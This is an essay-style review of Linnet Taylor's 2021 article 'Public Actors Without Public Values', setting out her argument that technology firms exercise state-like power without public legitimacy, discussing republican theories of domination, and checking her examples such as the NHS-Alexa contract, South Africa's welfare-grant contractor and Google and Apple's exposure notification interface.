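# Linnet Taylor's "Public Actors Without Public Values": domination, legitimacy and the regulation of technology firms

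## The article and the three ways firms come to act on the public

*Public Actors Without Public Values* is a 2021 article by Linnet Taylor on the political power of technology firms, published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Taylor is Professor of International Data Governance at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. She later co-edited Routledge's *Transgressive Tech*, a collection of essays on firms that move into sectors whose practices and ethics differ from their own. In the article, she argues that companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook now act on whole populations, as governments do, but without the accountability that people demand of governments. She sees a danger of domination, which in political philosophy means subjection to another's arbitrary power, and asks what would make the firms' power legitimate. The article is about data technology in general and treats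 AI as its latest phase.

Taylor submitted the article on 1 April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The journal accepted it that November, published it online on 20 January 2021 and included it in its December 2021 issue. Several of her examples come from the pandemic. She must have added at least one of them, Google and Apple's exposure notification project, during revision, because the firms announced it only on 10 April 2020, according to their *Exposure Notification Frequently Asked Questions* (2020).

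### Public sector and public sphere

Much of the article depends on the distinction between the public sector and the public sphere. By the public sector, Taylor means the actors and institutions that work mainly under the auspices of government, such as ministries and state health services. The public sphere is the space in which anyone performs public functions or deals with matters of public concern. Taylor takes this usage broadly from the American philosopher John Dewey. It is wider than the familiar sense of a realm of public debate, and includes paying out welfare grants as well as debating them.

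Taylor describes the public sphere as the place where population-level intervention happens, meaning action through data or technology that can affect most or all people in a country, whether or not they are customers. She also describes it as a place where people can experience such an intervention as social and political, and can understand and respond to it together.

Taylor distinguishes the public sector from the public sphere because a firm can act in the public sphere while staying wholly outside the public sector. Most legal systems attach scrutiny to the sector, so a company that takes over part of a ministry's work usually doesn't have to answer freedom-of-information requests or face a parliament, as the ministry does. Drawing on research by Colona and Jaffe into mixed forms of governance, Taylor also argues that such arrangements change what a state regards as acceptable over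 the longer term. Her example is China in 2020, where the authorities worked with mobile network operators on tools for controlling the epidemic, and those tools soon became part of everyday government.

### Contracting and independent reach

Taylor distinguishes three ways in which firms come to act on the public. One is contracting, in which a firm builds a capacity that the state lacks, then becomes a government contractor while remaining a private business with private aims. Her example is Cash Paymaster Services, which distributed South Africa's welfare grants and became too necessary for the state to drop.

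A firm can also come to act on the public without going through government, by attracting so many users that its platform becomes a way to reach a whole population for political, economic or social purposes. Taylor says this makes the company in effect a public service provider. The firm can influence the public passively. A social media ranking algorithm designed to hold attention may also amplify some political messages over others, or spread false claims about health, without anyone at the firm deciding to intervene in politics.

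Taylor's main example here is the contact-tracing technology of 2020. Contact tracing means finding and warning people who have been near an infected person, and health authorities wanted to use phones for it. Almost all smartphones run on software from Apple or Google. On 20 May 2020, the two companies released an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that other developers' software can call. Public health agencies then built their own apps with it. A phone with the feature switched on used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to detect other such phones nearby, and alerted its owner if one of those phones' owners later reported a positive test. According to AppleInsider (2020), 22 countries and several US states had access on launch day.

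Taylor mistakenly describes the interface as a channel through which information about smartphone users' locations and contacts with each other could flow to anyone building an app. *Exposure Notification API launches to support public health agencies*, a joint statement by Google and Apple, describes a system that people had to opt into and that neither collected nor used a phone's location. Only public health authorities could use the interface, as Google repeated in *An update on Exposure Notifications*.

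The conditions that the companies set for governments illustrate her point better than her own description does. According to MacRumors (2020), the companies allowed only one app per country, unless the country had chosen a regional approach. The app needed users' consent before it used the interface and again before it shared a positive result, and it could not request location access or use the data for advertising. Most of these rules protected privacy, but two companies wrote them, and a government that wanted a different design had to comply or do without the interface.

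The project ended in a similar way. Most US states shut down their systems when the federal public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023, as Melanie Padgett Powers wrote for the Association of Public Health Laboratories. The interface has been unavailable since 18 September 2023, according to Google's *Exposure Notifications API service update*. Wehealth, which ran an app that relied on it, told users that it did not know the companies' reasons and had "no choice or say in this matter".

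Facebook's Libra is the more ambitious case. In 2019 the company proposed a digital currency that would run worldwide on private networks, backed by reserves held by private firms. France's finance minister objected that a single actor with more than two billion users was putting states' monetary sovereignty at stake. Libra never launched. Its backers renamed it Diem in December 2020 and sold its assets in early 2022, after sustained resistance from regulators. Taylor, who finished the article before that outcome was known, uses the proposal to show what a firm with enough users can attempt on its own initiative.

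### The hybrid type and the NHS agreement

In the type that Taylor calls hybrid, a government allows or invites a firm into public space and explicitly declines to regulate what it does there. Typically, she writes, the firm invests in some capacity for commercial reasons and ends up with a monopoly on data about a core public service. It uses that data to enter new markets and develop products, which then win it government contracts. Cloud computing followed a similar path. It began when companies rented out computing power they did not need themselves. Taylor cites a 2019 count by the activist group Mijente, which found that Amazon's cloud business held 204 US federal authorisations to maintain government data, compared with 150 for Microsoft and 27 for Google.

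Taylor's leading example is the British government's agreement with Amazon over Alexa, the company's voice assistant. The government announced the agreement on 10 July 2019 in *NHS health information available through Amazon's Alexa* (2019). People would be able to ask Alexa questions such as how to treat a migraine and hear answers from the National Health Service (NHS) website. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, said this would reduce the pressure on doctors and pharmacists.

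Taylor, relying on a *Guardian* report, writes that the government gave Amazon access to NHS "data", which a reader could easily take to mean patient records. The contract, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Master Content License Agreement* (2018), covers the health service's general information on symptoms, causes and definitions, together with the NHS logo and the interface through which Amazon's computers fetch the text. No clause in the published version mentions patient records, although the department blacked out parts of it. A health minister, Baroness Blackwood, told Parliament that the department was sharing no patient data, and Amazon gave the same assurance in *Alexa, how do I treat a migraine?*.

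The terms were still generous to Amazon, which received a worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable licence and paid nothing for it. Amazon may build and sell products that use the material, pass these rights on to other manufacturers of Alexa devices, and use the content in its advertising. The department may not issue a press release about the arrangement without Amazon's consent. Amazon does not have to use the NHS text. In *Alexa, what is hidden behind your contract with the NHS?*, the campaigning charity Privacy International reported that when its staff asked Alexa health questions in 2019, some of the answers came from the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

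Taylor goes too far when she writes that the NHS has no control over Amazon's use of its material. Under its contract with the Department of Health and Social Care, Amazon must credit the NHS when Alexa reads out NHS content, must not alter the substance, and must make commercially reasonable efforts to apply corrections. Amazon also agreed to stop publishing the content externally if either side ended the arrangement.

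The deal was not exclusive either. More than 2,000 other organisations were using NHS health advice in a similar way, according to the government's figures in PublicTechnology's *Amazon's NHS contract redacted over tech firm's acceptance of 'non-standard terms'* (2020). NHSX (2019), then the health service's digital unit, confirmed that the interfaces existed before the deal. This makes it an awkward example, because Taylor herself distinguishes the use of open data, which anyone can access, from the cases that trouble her. Her remaining complaint is that a company may profit from taxpayer-funded material on terms that the public cannot fully read.

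Contracts Finder (2019), the government's procurement site, lists the agreement as a £0 contract awarded without competition, with an end date of 15 October 2024. It also marks the contract as withdrawn but gives no date or reason, and the listing does not show whether Alexa still uses NHS pages.

### How this differs from ordinary partnership

Governments have long hired private companies, but Taylor argues that the cases that concern her differ in where the firm's capacity comes from. In a conventional public-private partnership, the firm already works in the field, as when an engineering company builds a bridge or a software company builds an online tax portal. In Taylor's cases, a firm has developed data processing, storage or analytics for an unrelated purpose and then moves it into health, welfare or migration. The firm arrives without the values, norms and skills that people already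 working in the field have acquired.

She takes this point from the philosopher Tamar Sharon, who analysed the Google and Apple interface in 2020. Sharon builds on Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of separate spheres, each with its own proper grounds for advantage. On this account, Google and Apple earned their position in digital goods fairly, but then converted it into influence over health, where expertise in epidemiology should count, and over politics, where democratic accountability should count.

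If a privatised railway runs late or dangerously, voters can hold the responsible ministry to account because it chose to privatise the line. No ministry is answerable in this way for a company that invents a new system and finds a public use for it. This contrast fits the hybrid and independent cases better than contracting, where a government has chosen the firm. Taylor accepts that governments should answer for what they privatise or procure, but she objects that with contractors this responsibility tends to be rhetorical in practice, since the public seldom sees how the state buys these services or how firms carry them out.

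Two refusals to disclose documents show the problem of visibility. The British health department published the Amazon contract in October 2019, ten months after signing it and only after freedom-of-information requests from Privacy International and others. It blacked out passages including the notice periods and the consequences for Amazon of failing to meet the terms. The department explained that disclosure would reveal non-standard terms that Amazon had accepted and weaken the company's position in negotiations with others. It added that the public's interest was "largely focussed on the issue of sharing personal data", which the hidden clauses did not concern.

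Taylor reads this reply as claiming that Amazon's commercial interest outranks the public interest, and that the public interest is limited to data protection. In its full letter, the department did concede that the public had an interest in understanding the arrangement, but it held that the visible parts of the contract satisfied that interest.

The other refusal came from Frontex, the European Union's border agency. The EU had encouraged a market in migration statistics drawn from big data, and vendors responded with projects to track and predict migrants' movements. Taylor reports that a freedom-of-information request in 2019 asked Frontex for documents on this work. The agency identified 28 and withheld 27, saying that their release would harm the companies' commercial interests and that it could find no overriding public interest in disclosure. In Taylor's view, Frontex, like the public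 body in London, treated firms' work on a public matter as their private business.

### Four risks and the argument

Taylor names four risks that follow when firms gain some of the reach of government. The first is scale. Firms collect so much data, so invisibly, that individuals can hardly avoid supplying it and states can hardly avoid asking for it. The second is to citizenship. Companies now influence elections and help determine which migrants the authorities see or who goes to jail. Regulators are equipped mainly for concrete harms, such as a data leak or a wrongful denial of service, and they miss slower effects, such as people growing cautious about what they say.

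Her third concern is vulnerability, old and new. Automated welfare systems can pass an error from office to office, and they remove the social worker who might have noticed it. Technology vendors have also tested digital identity systems on refugees, who serve as a new market and as proof that the product works. People often have no way to seek redress across borders. Taylor imagines a Syrian refugee in Lebanon who wants to challenge how the World Food Programme analyses data with its American partner, Palantir. The refugee would have to find out what Palantir is doing, then bring a claim against a foreign company or a UN body with legal immunity, through a Lebanese state whose data protection law serves commerce more than people.

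Taylor concludes cautiously that we "may need" to hold firms to the standards of the public sector. Her argument has the following steps, though she does not number them.

1. Technology firms act on populations. Their interventions can affect most or all people in a country, including people who never chose to be customers.
2. People increasingly cannot opt out, because states rely on commercial technology for basic public functions and because a few firms control services that are hard to avoid.
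3. The power is largely unchecked. Firms operate mostly outside the rules that limit what a state may do to its citizens, and governments often shield them from scrutiny.
4. Power that people can neither escape nor check dominates them.
5. Power over the public therefore needs political legitimacy, which asks more of a firm than obedience to the law.
6. Business ethics, private law and data protection cannot supply that legitimacy. Business ethics and private law were not designed for political questions, and data protection presupposes informed individuals who can control what happens to their data.
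7. Firms should therefore meet public standards of justification and accountability, in proportion to how state-like their actions are.

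## Domination by technology firms

Taylor takes the word domination from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that understands freedom as the absence of domination. Its standard example is an enslaved person with a kindly master who never gives orders, punishes or interferes. The master could do any of these things at any time, and nobody would stop him. Republicanism therefore considers the enslaved person unfree, because they live at the master's discretion and will probably put a good deal of effort into keeping him happy. Anyone who thinks that freedom means being left alone has to call this person free, at least while the master remains kind.

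In 1996 the philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to revive this idea, set out three conditions for domination. One party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, can do so at will and with impunity, and can do so in choices the other is in a position to make. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, an application of republican thought to AI, stresses that either domination or interference can occur without the other. A kindly master dominates without interfering. A friend who locks an alcoholic's drinks cupboard interferes, but the alcoholic may be grateful. Governments constantly interfere through taxes and laws, but for Pettit they need not dominate anyone if citizens control what they do.

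For Taylor, the attraction is that a firm cannot answer the charge by showing that it has behaved well so far.

### Two definitions

Taylor uses two definitions of domination and does not choose between them. When she discusses welfare in South Africa, she uses three conditions from Frank Lovett's 2010 book *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*: an imbalance of power, dependency and arbitrariness. When she turns to multinational companies, she quotes a 2016 article by Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, who define domination as "subjection to the arbitrary power of another actor".

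Laborde and Ronzoni argue that multinationals dominate states too. The companies in effect make rules that the states where they operate have to accept. Governments change their policies under this pressure, which leaves them less able to solve problems and less accountable to their own citizens. Taylor considers this, on the whole, a fair description of the technology sector.

The two definitions can lead to different conclusions because only Lovett's lists dependency as a separate condition. Suppose a company compiles profiles of people and sells them to insurers. A woman who has never heard of the company may be subject to its arbitrary power, but it is hard to say what she depends on it for. The company dominates her under Laborde and Ronzoni's definition, but it is unclear whether it does under Lovett's. The same problem arises with a customer who could easily go elsewhere. Domination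 comes in degrees for Lovett, as Maas (2025) explains in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, so a weak dependency may mean mild domination rather than none. But Taylor wants to cover people who were never customers, so she needs either the looser definition or an account of how these people depend on the firm.

### South Africa's welfare grants

In February 2012 the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), the public body responsible for welfare grants, gave Cash Paymaster Services (CPS) a five-year contract to pay them in all nine provinces. About 15 million people relied on the grants. CPS, a subsidiary of the technology firm Net1, used biometric checks such as fingerprints and voice recognition to confirm who was collecting the money. Taylor, drawing on research by Foley and Swilling, writes that CPS used the data it gathered to create a private marketplace, where Net1's other subsidiaries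 sold products and services to grant recipients and took payment directly from their welfare accounts.

Two of Lovett's conditions clearly apply. The company held the records and ran the payment system, and the people it paid were some of the poorest in the country, who could neither choose another payment provider nor do without the money. Whether its power over them was arbitrary depends on what the courts did about it, and Taylor's account of that needs correcting.

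Taylor writes that the contract continued even after CPS "was judged to be engaging in corruption and fraud". South Africa's highest court, the Constitutional Court, made no such finding when it ruled on the contract in *AllPay Consolidated Investment Holdings (Pty) Ltd v Chief Executive Officer* (2013), a case brought by AllPay, a losing bidder. The court held the award invalid for two reasons. SASSA had not checked CPS's claim that its black economic empowerment partners would carry out more than 74% of the work. It had also issued a late notice that made biometric checks at payment a requirement instead of a preference, without making clear what bidders had to provide. AllPay's score then fell from 70.42% to 58.68%, below the 70% threshold. That left CPS as the only bidder, so nobody compared prices.

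The legal blog Constitutionally Speaking reported that the court had found no corruption in the award. The judges remarked that an unfair process may be a symptom of corruption, but they were explaining why procedure matters, not describing CPS. In April 2014 they called SASSA's own irregular conduct the "sole cause" of the award's invalidity.

This mistake weakens Taylor's argument less than it might seem to, because republicans object to a master's power over others whatever his character, and recipients would have depended just as heavily on a scrupulous CPS.

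In *Allpay Consolidated Investment Holdings (Pty) Ltd and Others v Chief Executive Officer* (2014), the Constitutional Court of South Africa suspended the declaration of invalidity so that payments would not stop, and told SASSA to run the tender again. It also held that CPS was an "organ of state" for the purposes of the contract, so the constitution bound it much as it binds a government department. The court reasoned that CPS had become the gatekeeper of the right to social security, and that the work was public in nature whoever did it. The company was therefore accountable to the people of South Africa for that part of its business, including its profits, and could not simply abandon the work.

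On paper this is close to what Taylor wants for technology firms in general, and it means that CPS's power was not wholly arbitrary in law. In practice the right to contest that power worked too slowly to give recipients much protection against monthly deductions. The judges noted in 2014 that it was unclear how well the system protected recipients' confidential information and whether a contractor could make money from it. They required a privacy safeguard in the replacement tender, but SASSA never awarded that tender. It was March 2017 before the judges, in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017), barred anyone from inviting recipients to "opt in" to sharing confidential information for marketing. By then CPS had been paying grants for almost five years. Recipients had also needed others to go to court, first a commercial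 rival and then the Black Sash Trust, a human rights organisation.

### Did the firm dominate the state as well?

The 2017 case arose because SASSA broke a promise it had made to the court in November 2015 to take over the payments itself when the contract expired on 31 March 2017. Its officials knew by April 2016 that they could not, and CPS and others repeatedly warned them, but SASSA did not tell the court until 28 February 2017. The minister and SASSA then said that no one but CPS could pay the grants for the foreseeable future. The judges extended the invalid contract for twelve months on the same terms, with an audit of CPS's profits.

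The state depended on CPS, and its dependence had grown during the contract. CPS said it had spent R1.3 billion on equipment and that a successor would probably have to register recipients again. SASSA explained that a short replacement contract would attract hardly any bidders, because a newcomer would need years to recover its costs.

The state's dependence on CPS is not in itself domination. In 2014 CPS argued that it would be free to leave if the Constitutional Court declared its contract invalid, but the court rejected this and made it stay. Three years later it could ask the Treasury to review its price, but it could not set a new one. If a state can order a firm to keep working at the old price and open its books, the firm does not hold arbitrary power over the state, however badly the state needs it. The recipients were in a much worse position because they depended on CPS to pay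 them and on SASSA to keep the system going, and they had no power to command either.

The case is therefore good evidence that a contractor can dominate the public, but weak evidence for Laborde and Ronzoni's claim about states. Google and Apple's terms for contact-tracing apps fit that claim better, because governments had to accept them or go without the interface.

The litigation continued for years after the events Taylor describes. A later order, which Politicsweb published, kept CPS making cash payments while a panel of experts reported to the court every month. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Appeal found no lawful basis for an additional R316 million fee for registering recipients and other beneficiaries, according to LawLibrary's summary. In 2021 the Constitutional Court was still dealing with the consequences of its 2017 order, in a judgment that Polity reproduced.

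### Platforms that people can leave

Social media is a harder case for Taylor, because nobody has to have an account. If a user can easily leave and join a rival, Lovett's condition of dependency is not met. Competition also gives the firm a reason to treat users well, since it loses them if it doesn't. Republicans should take this objection seriously, because being able to leave is one of the best protections against domination.

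One reply is that leaving is harder than it appears. In *Digital Domination*, an article on social media and democracy, Aytac (2022) points out that a network becomes more valuable as more people use it, which pushes the industry towards monopoly. People who leave the biggest platforms keep their legal right to speak but lose much of their audience. Newspapers and broadcasters are a poor substitute because they mostly treat citizens as an audience, and local associations need larger media to reach anyone beyond their members. Hamilton adds that avoiding Google's data collection would mean disconnecting from most of the internet, including at work.

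Platforms have given ordinary people new opportunities to be heard, and a defender might say that this outweighs the companies' power. Aytac answers with a comparison to debt. A loan gives a borrower more options, but it may also give the lender a dangerous hold over what the borrower does next.

This reply is persuasive for a dominant network that campaigners have to use to organise, but much less so for one of several similar video apps.

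Taylor argues that consumers can leave a business they dislike, but that leaving doesn't help when the business affects them as members of society. Someone who has never used Facebook still lives under a government that Facebook's users helped to elect. Hamilton makes the same point about politicians and laws.

A platform can still affect people who leave it, but affecting them does not necessarily mean dominating them. On Aytac's account, a rich person with plenty of free time for politics has more influence than other citizens but does not dominate them. Aytac likewise says that conventional media companies can distort public debate and may dominate their journalists, but do not directly control what citizens can say. By this reasoning, a platform that sways an election has harmed a non-user's political equality without gaining power over her choices. Aytac also suggests that a platform's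 users, rather than all citizens, should decide how it is run, since anyone who wants a vote can sign up. Taylor could hardly accept this, because population-level intervention, as she uses the term, includes people who never became customers.

Her reply is strongest when a firm's system helps to decide something about a particular person, as in her examples of migration and jail, because that person can't avoid the system by deleting an account. Non-users may also come to depend on a platform when public bodies start using it, as when the World Health Organization adopted WhatsApp for messages about Covid-19. Her reply is weaker when a ranking algorithm gradually shifts public opinion, which may be better described as unequal influence than as domination.

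A platform that people cannot avoid does not dominate them if they control it through the law. Aytac considers the objection that democratic states already regulate platforms heavily and finds this control incomplete. Companies decide what vague terms such as "hate speech" mean in practice, and where the law threatens penalties for removing too little, they have an incentive to remove too much. Legislation also changes more slowly than the companies do. These are good reasons to think that some arbitrary power remains, but how much depends on the particular law and how well regulators enforce it.

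### Private power with a public target

Taylor says that theorists of domination had so far analysed states, not companies, as threats to freedom, with the notable exception of Bart van der Sloot's work on how the European Court of Human Rights decides surveillance cases. The claim is too strong. Early feminists such as Mary Wollstonecraft used republican ideas against the power of husbands, and Pettit discusses domination in the family, the workplace and the economy. Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) is about employers' power. Taylor cites Laborde and Ronzoni in support of her claim, but later quotes them on multinationals. A safer claim would be that few republicans had examined the power of technology firms over whole populations.

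Pettit regards domination by private parties as a problem of social justice, and thinks the state should protect people from it. He treats political legitimacy as a separate matter, which concerns whether citizens control the state itself. On this division, a platform's power is private however large it grows, and the state should restrain it as it restrains employers and lenders. Taylor also wants firms to justify their power to the public, roughly as governments must, so she needs a reason to apply the demands of political legitimacy to private firms.

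Aytac classifies domination by its target instead of by who holds the power. A husband who controls his wife's domestic life dominates her privately. If he can also stop her from exercising her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen too. Aytac calls a private actor's power of this kind over citizens "quasi-public" domination, and argues that social media companies have this power in two ways.

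Social media companies have direct power over citizens because they can remove posts and suspend accounts. Twitter did this to Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted in support of Black Lives Matter. Aytac considers this domination even if a moderator's decision is right, as long as citizens have no control over it. The companies also have indirect power because their algorithms affect who hears whom. An algorithm that rewards outrage makes patient discussion harder to find. Aytac argues that using an algorithm to encourage civility would also be domination, since it would make it harder for people to confront opponents or organise with those who agree with them.

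The indirect argument is the weaker of the two. Aytac acknowledges that the evidence on online echo chambers is mixed and that the claim may hold only for some users. The argument would also apply to any way of ordering posts, because each makes some kinds of conversation easier than others. The objection must therefore be to the lack of public control over how posts are ordered, and Aytac says in a note that narrowing people's options is not enough for domination.

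Aytac strengthens Taylor's case by explaining why a private company's power can raise a question of democratic legitimacy even if the company does none of the government's work. Citizens rely on protest and public argument to control the state, and they rely on the state to protect them from domination by employers, lenders and other private parties. The problem is therefore more urgent, because a company that can interfere with protest and public argument also puts that protection at risk.

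Aytac's category is narrower than Taylor's, however. It concerns political choices, such as speaking, protesting and organising. CPS had power over people's income, and a company that takes deductions from a welfare account does not obviously interfere with the recipient's political choices. By Aytac's test, South Africa's grant recipients may have suffered only private domination. The South African judges reached a different result because they considered the function CPS performed, and paying social grants is a public function. Taylor's idea of the public sphere, where public functions count as public whoever performs them, is closer to the judges' test than to Aytac's. She would do best to use both tests, asking whether contractors perform a public function and whether platforms have power over political choices.

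Taylor and Aytac also disagree about the state's role. Taylor calls the state the only actor powerful enough to stop companies from acting harmfully. Aytac gives a larger role to social movements and alternative platforms, and thinks republicans expect too much of the state, because private power affects how it works.

### Republican accounts of AI

Hamilton extends the argument to AI, mainly the algorithms behind advertising and social media, and distinguishes domination of individuals from domination of political communities. At the individual level, Hamilton looks for people who change their behaviour before anyone has interfered with them, like the enslaved person who flatters the master. One example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser so that targeted advertisements won't give away the surprise. The example is unconvincing because Hamilton follows Pettit in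 holding that unjust interference involves a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and an advertisement that spoils a proposal does so by accident.

The political examples are better. When Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, executives in another country had to decide whether to allow the content, and the victims had no authority over them. This example adds a clear description of domination across borders to Taylor's account, in which the people under a company's power cannot control it even through their own government. Hamilton also disagrees with Aytac about older media, and grants that newspapers and television may pose a similar threat.

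Maas looks more closely at dependency, focusing on machine learning systems in areas such as healthcare and public administration. Following Cristiano Castelfranchi, Maas holds that one person has power over another when the second depends on the first to achieve a goal. Maas applies this to the developers who build a system, the organisation that uses it, and the "end-users" about whom it makes predictions or decisions. If a bank uses an algorithm to assess loans, the applicant depends on both the bank and the people who chose the training data and set the acceptable error rate. Maas argues that the applicant is at least at risk of domination when no one can explain the result or be made to answer for it.

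This shows how a company that sells a system to a government can have power over people who deal only with the government. How much power it has depends on what officials do with the system's output. If a caseworker regularly checks and overrules the output, the company has influence over the applicant but not the final say. If the caseworker simply accepts it, the company's choices largely determine the decision, and the applicant may not know who made those choices.

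## Legitimacy and public consent

Taylor responds to the danger of domination by asking what would make a firm's power over the public legitimate. She contrasts a thin standard with a thick one. On the thin standard, a firm acts legitimately if it keeps to its own mission and obeys the law. She understands the British government's defence of its agreement with Amazon as an appeal to this standard. The thick standard is closer to what people demand of a state. A firm meets it only if it can justify its power to the public and the public can hold it to account.

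Taylor imagines Amazon using public-sector data to enter healthcare or insurance. People who judged Amazon as they judge a government would ask which law allows it to shape public health, while those who judged it as a business would find only its commercial interests. Taylor doubts that these interests are enough to limit power on that scale.

### When a firm needs thick legitimacy

Taylor would ask this only of some companies. They include firms that sort and categorise citizens so that someone can intervene on a whole population, firms whose activities have large effects on fundamental rights such as free speech and association, and firms that take on information policy usually handled by governments, such as public health advice or emergency information.

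These three functions fit some of Taylor's cases better than others. Alexa's answers from the NHS website are public health information, and a platform that removes posts affects free speech. But Libra does not clearly belong under any of the three, although a private world currency is one of her most state-like examples. Neither does paying welfare grants, unless checking recipients' fingerprints counts as sorting them. Her general principle, that the demands on a firm should grow as its actions become more state-like, covers both cases, so the three functions are better read as examples than as a complete test.

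Taylor considers a standard of legitimacy that companies could take from business ethics. Demuijnck and Fasterling call a firm normatively legitimate if people would approve of its whole business model and practices once fully informed, and empirically legitimate if people perceive it as legitimate. They warn that this perception may depend on hidden or misrepresented information. Taylor finds both ideas "paper-thin" because technology firms hide how they make money from data.

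Taylor's objection works against empirical legitimacy, but normative legitimacy already requires full information, so a secretive company could not show that it had normative legitimacy. The problem with normative legitimacy is that it doesn't require anyone to ask the public. The philosopher Jean Hampton made a similar complaint about political theories of hypothetical consent, which appeal to what people would agree to. She thought they implied a Platonic idea of authority, after Plato's proposal that specially virtuous philosophers should rule. A company that relies on its own estimate of what informed users would accept is in much the same position as those rulers.

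Actual acceptance does not solve the problem either. *The Normativity of Social Licence* (2023) argues that it is hard to explain how "social licence", a business term for public acceptance of a company's activities, gives the company moral permission to act.

### Effective and justified authority

Taylor next draws on the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an actor is legitimate if people accept its authority and agree that they should obey it. She contrasts this view with that of the philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks whether the actor's power is justified.

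Taylor uses two examples to distinguish effective authority from legitimate authority. A first-aider who asks a crowd to stand back from someone who has fallen ill in the street has effective authority. People comply, but a doctor among them might refuse and take over. A firefighter who tells residents to leave because their neighbourhood is at risk has legitimate authority. Taylor says she would be unlikely to refuse to leave, whatever she thought of the danger.

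Taylor's first-aider is a less clear case than she suggests. In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar summarises Raz's defence of the law as the claim that people have reason to obey if obeying reliably works better than relying on their own judgement. By that test, a competent first-aider has justified authority over untrained bystanders but not over the doctor. The firefighter also holds a public office, which a public body granted and can take away. That is a better reason for treating the two differently, and technology firms hold no such office.

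Taylor then asks which kind of authority Facebook exercises when it allows or forbids speech. If Facebook is a business with merely effective control over its users, the natural remedies are data protection and competition law, but if it claims legitimate authority, the dispute belongs in politics. She thinks the business description is inadequate on its own, and points out that state authorities increasingly call Facebook's managers to account for its political effects. This is evidence of how governments see the company, but it doesn't establish that Facebook claims legitimate authority.

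Lazar answers more directly in *Lecture II*, also from 2024, arguing that platforms may remove posts that break their rules, since otherwise they would have a duty to help people express themselves however obnoxiously they did it. The stakes are also lower than with state censorship, because a platform can take away a speaker's audience but not their property or liberty. On these points, content moderation looks like a business enforcing its own rules.

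But Lazar also holds that platforms govern, meaning they set, implement and enforce a community's norms. A platform that removes a post for harassing another user has judged between two people, whereas a targeted advertisement only tries to influence someone. To make that judgment, the platform needs the right to judge as well as the technical ability. Lazar adds that a company cannot avoid this requirement by calling its policies its own free expression.

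Good procedures do not give an institution the right to govern. Facebook created an Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. Lazar considers many of the board's rulings reasonable and procedurally impeccable, but thinks it lacks the authority to govern because its power comes from the company's unilateral decision to set it up.

Taylor sets aside much of the classic theory of legitimacy because it concerns coercion, and technology firms do not conscript people or go to war. Lazar's thought experiment about a virtual city called Pre-Emptopolis suggests that the question of legitimacy arises even without coercion. Its software makes every forbidden act impossible, such as stealing or sending a forbidden message, so the city needs neither police nor a duty to obey. Residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose what to forbid.

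### Two kinds of consent

One possible source of that right is the consent of the people a firm affects. In *Consent and Democracy*, Hampton models political authority as something people create through their own activity, which produces a governing convention. Taylor borrows Hampton's distinction between two reasons for cooperating. People give convention consent when they see no reasonable alternative to an authority, even if they think it unjust, and endorsement consent when they judge it morally justified.

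Convention consent alone cannot show that firms dominate the public, since many people obey governments on the same terms. Taylor adds the condition that people have no meaningful way to contest the firms' power, because states protect corporate interests as their own. She draws on Hampton's warning that a political system can absorb resistance by letting people reject particular officials or rules while its overall structure stays in place.

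Her example is Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner whose complaint about Facebook led the EU's highest court to strike down the Safe Harbour arrangement in 2015. Companies had used it to send Europeans' data to the United States. Taylor says that equally illegal transfers continued after a similar arrangement, Privacy Shield, replaced it. But the court struck down Privacy Shield too, in July 2020, so the example also supports the opposite conclusion, that the system allows some meaningful contest. One campaigner was able to bring down both arrangements, although it took him years of litigation.

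To show that people cooperate without endorsing, Taylor relies on Draper and Turow's *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019). They define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control the information digital companies hold about them but feel unable to. Taylor writes that they "find" that people regard the available responses as meaningless, which makes the article sound like a survey, but its stated aim is to propose a theoretical framework, building on earlier research into people's feelings of futility about privacy. Draper and Turow argue that resignation is a rational response to consumer surveillance and that routine corporate practices encourage it.

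If they are right, a company cannot cite its user numbers as proof of endorsement, because resigned and contented users may behave identically. But the framework can't establish how many users are resigned. It also concerns control over personal information, and someone who resents Facebook's data collection may not object to its influence on politics, or the reverse.

Taylor accepts that firms might be right that their contribution to public life outweighs the harm. If so, she says, one would expect evidence of real consent. She leaves open what endorsement consent to a company's activities would look like.

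### Why a public may fail to form

People can endorse or reject a firm's power only if they recognise it as a common problem. For Dewey, any intervention on the scale of public policy creates, as a side effect, a public that can contest it. But he observed in the 1920s that new technology can affect people who are not yet organised, and that existing political institutions may obstruct them. Taylor adds, drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes, that an issue goes unaddressed until it acquires a public. A company may introduce a product as something harmless, such as a social network or a digital assistant, and later find a political use for it. By then people are used to the product and may not see the new use as an issue.

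Another difficulty is that technology firms mediate the debate in which the public would judge them. If citizens learn about politics through commercial algorithms, those algorithms also influence what they learn about the firms.

This is a reason to expect weak opposition, but opposition can still form. Regulators' resistance helped end Libra, and campaigners forced the publication of Amazon's NHS contract. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, describes repeated public conflict over who gets to set the rules for online speech. Taylor's worry is more convincing for systems that few people knowingly encounter, such as the migration forecasts about which Frontex withheld documents.

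Taylor also doubts that there is a single public to ask. She draws on the critical theorist Nancy Fraser, who used the term "subaltern counter-publics" for the separate publics of subordinated groups. Taylor argues that the same exchange of data can be consensual for elites and oppressive for prisoners, indigenous groups or welfare recipients. Even among South Africa's grant recipients, digital payment may have served some people well while others struggled with a service in English. An overall approval rating would hide this difference. Better representation would let those who struggled challenge the arrangement, but Taylor thinks inclusion has limits, because political institutions often exclude the people best placed to recognise domination.

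### Humanitarian data

Taylor's hardest case is humanitarian aid, and her main example is the partnership between the World Food Programme (WFP) and Palantir, a data analytics company that also worked on predictive policing. Taylor describes Palantir as planning the logistics of aid for 92 million people. Her source on the partnership is a 2019 open letter to the WFP, and she does not report any misuse of recipients' data. She worries that the usual grounds for legitimacy are missing. Agencies with legal immunity can hardly base their legitimacy on complying with the law. Recipients have little part in the decisions, and people who need food can't realistically refuse the conditions attached to it.

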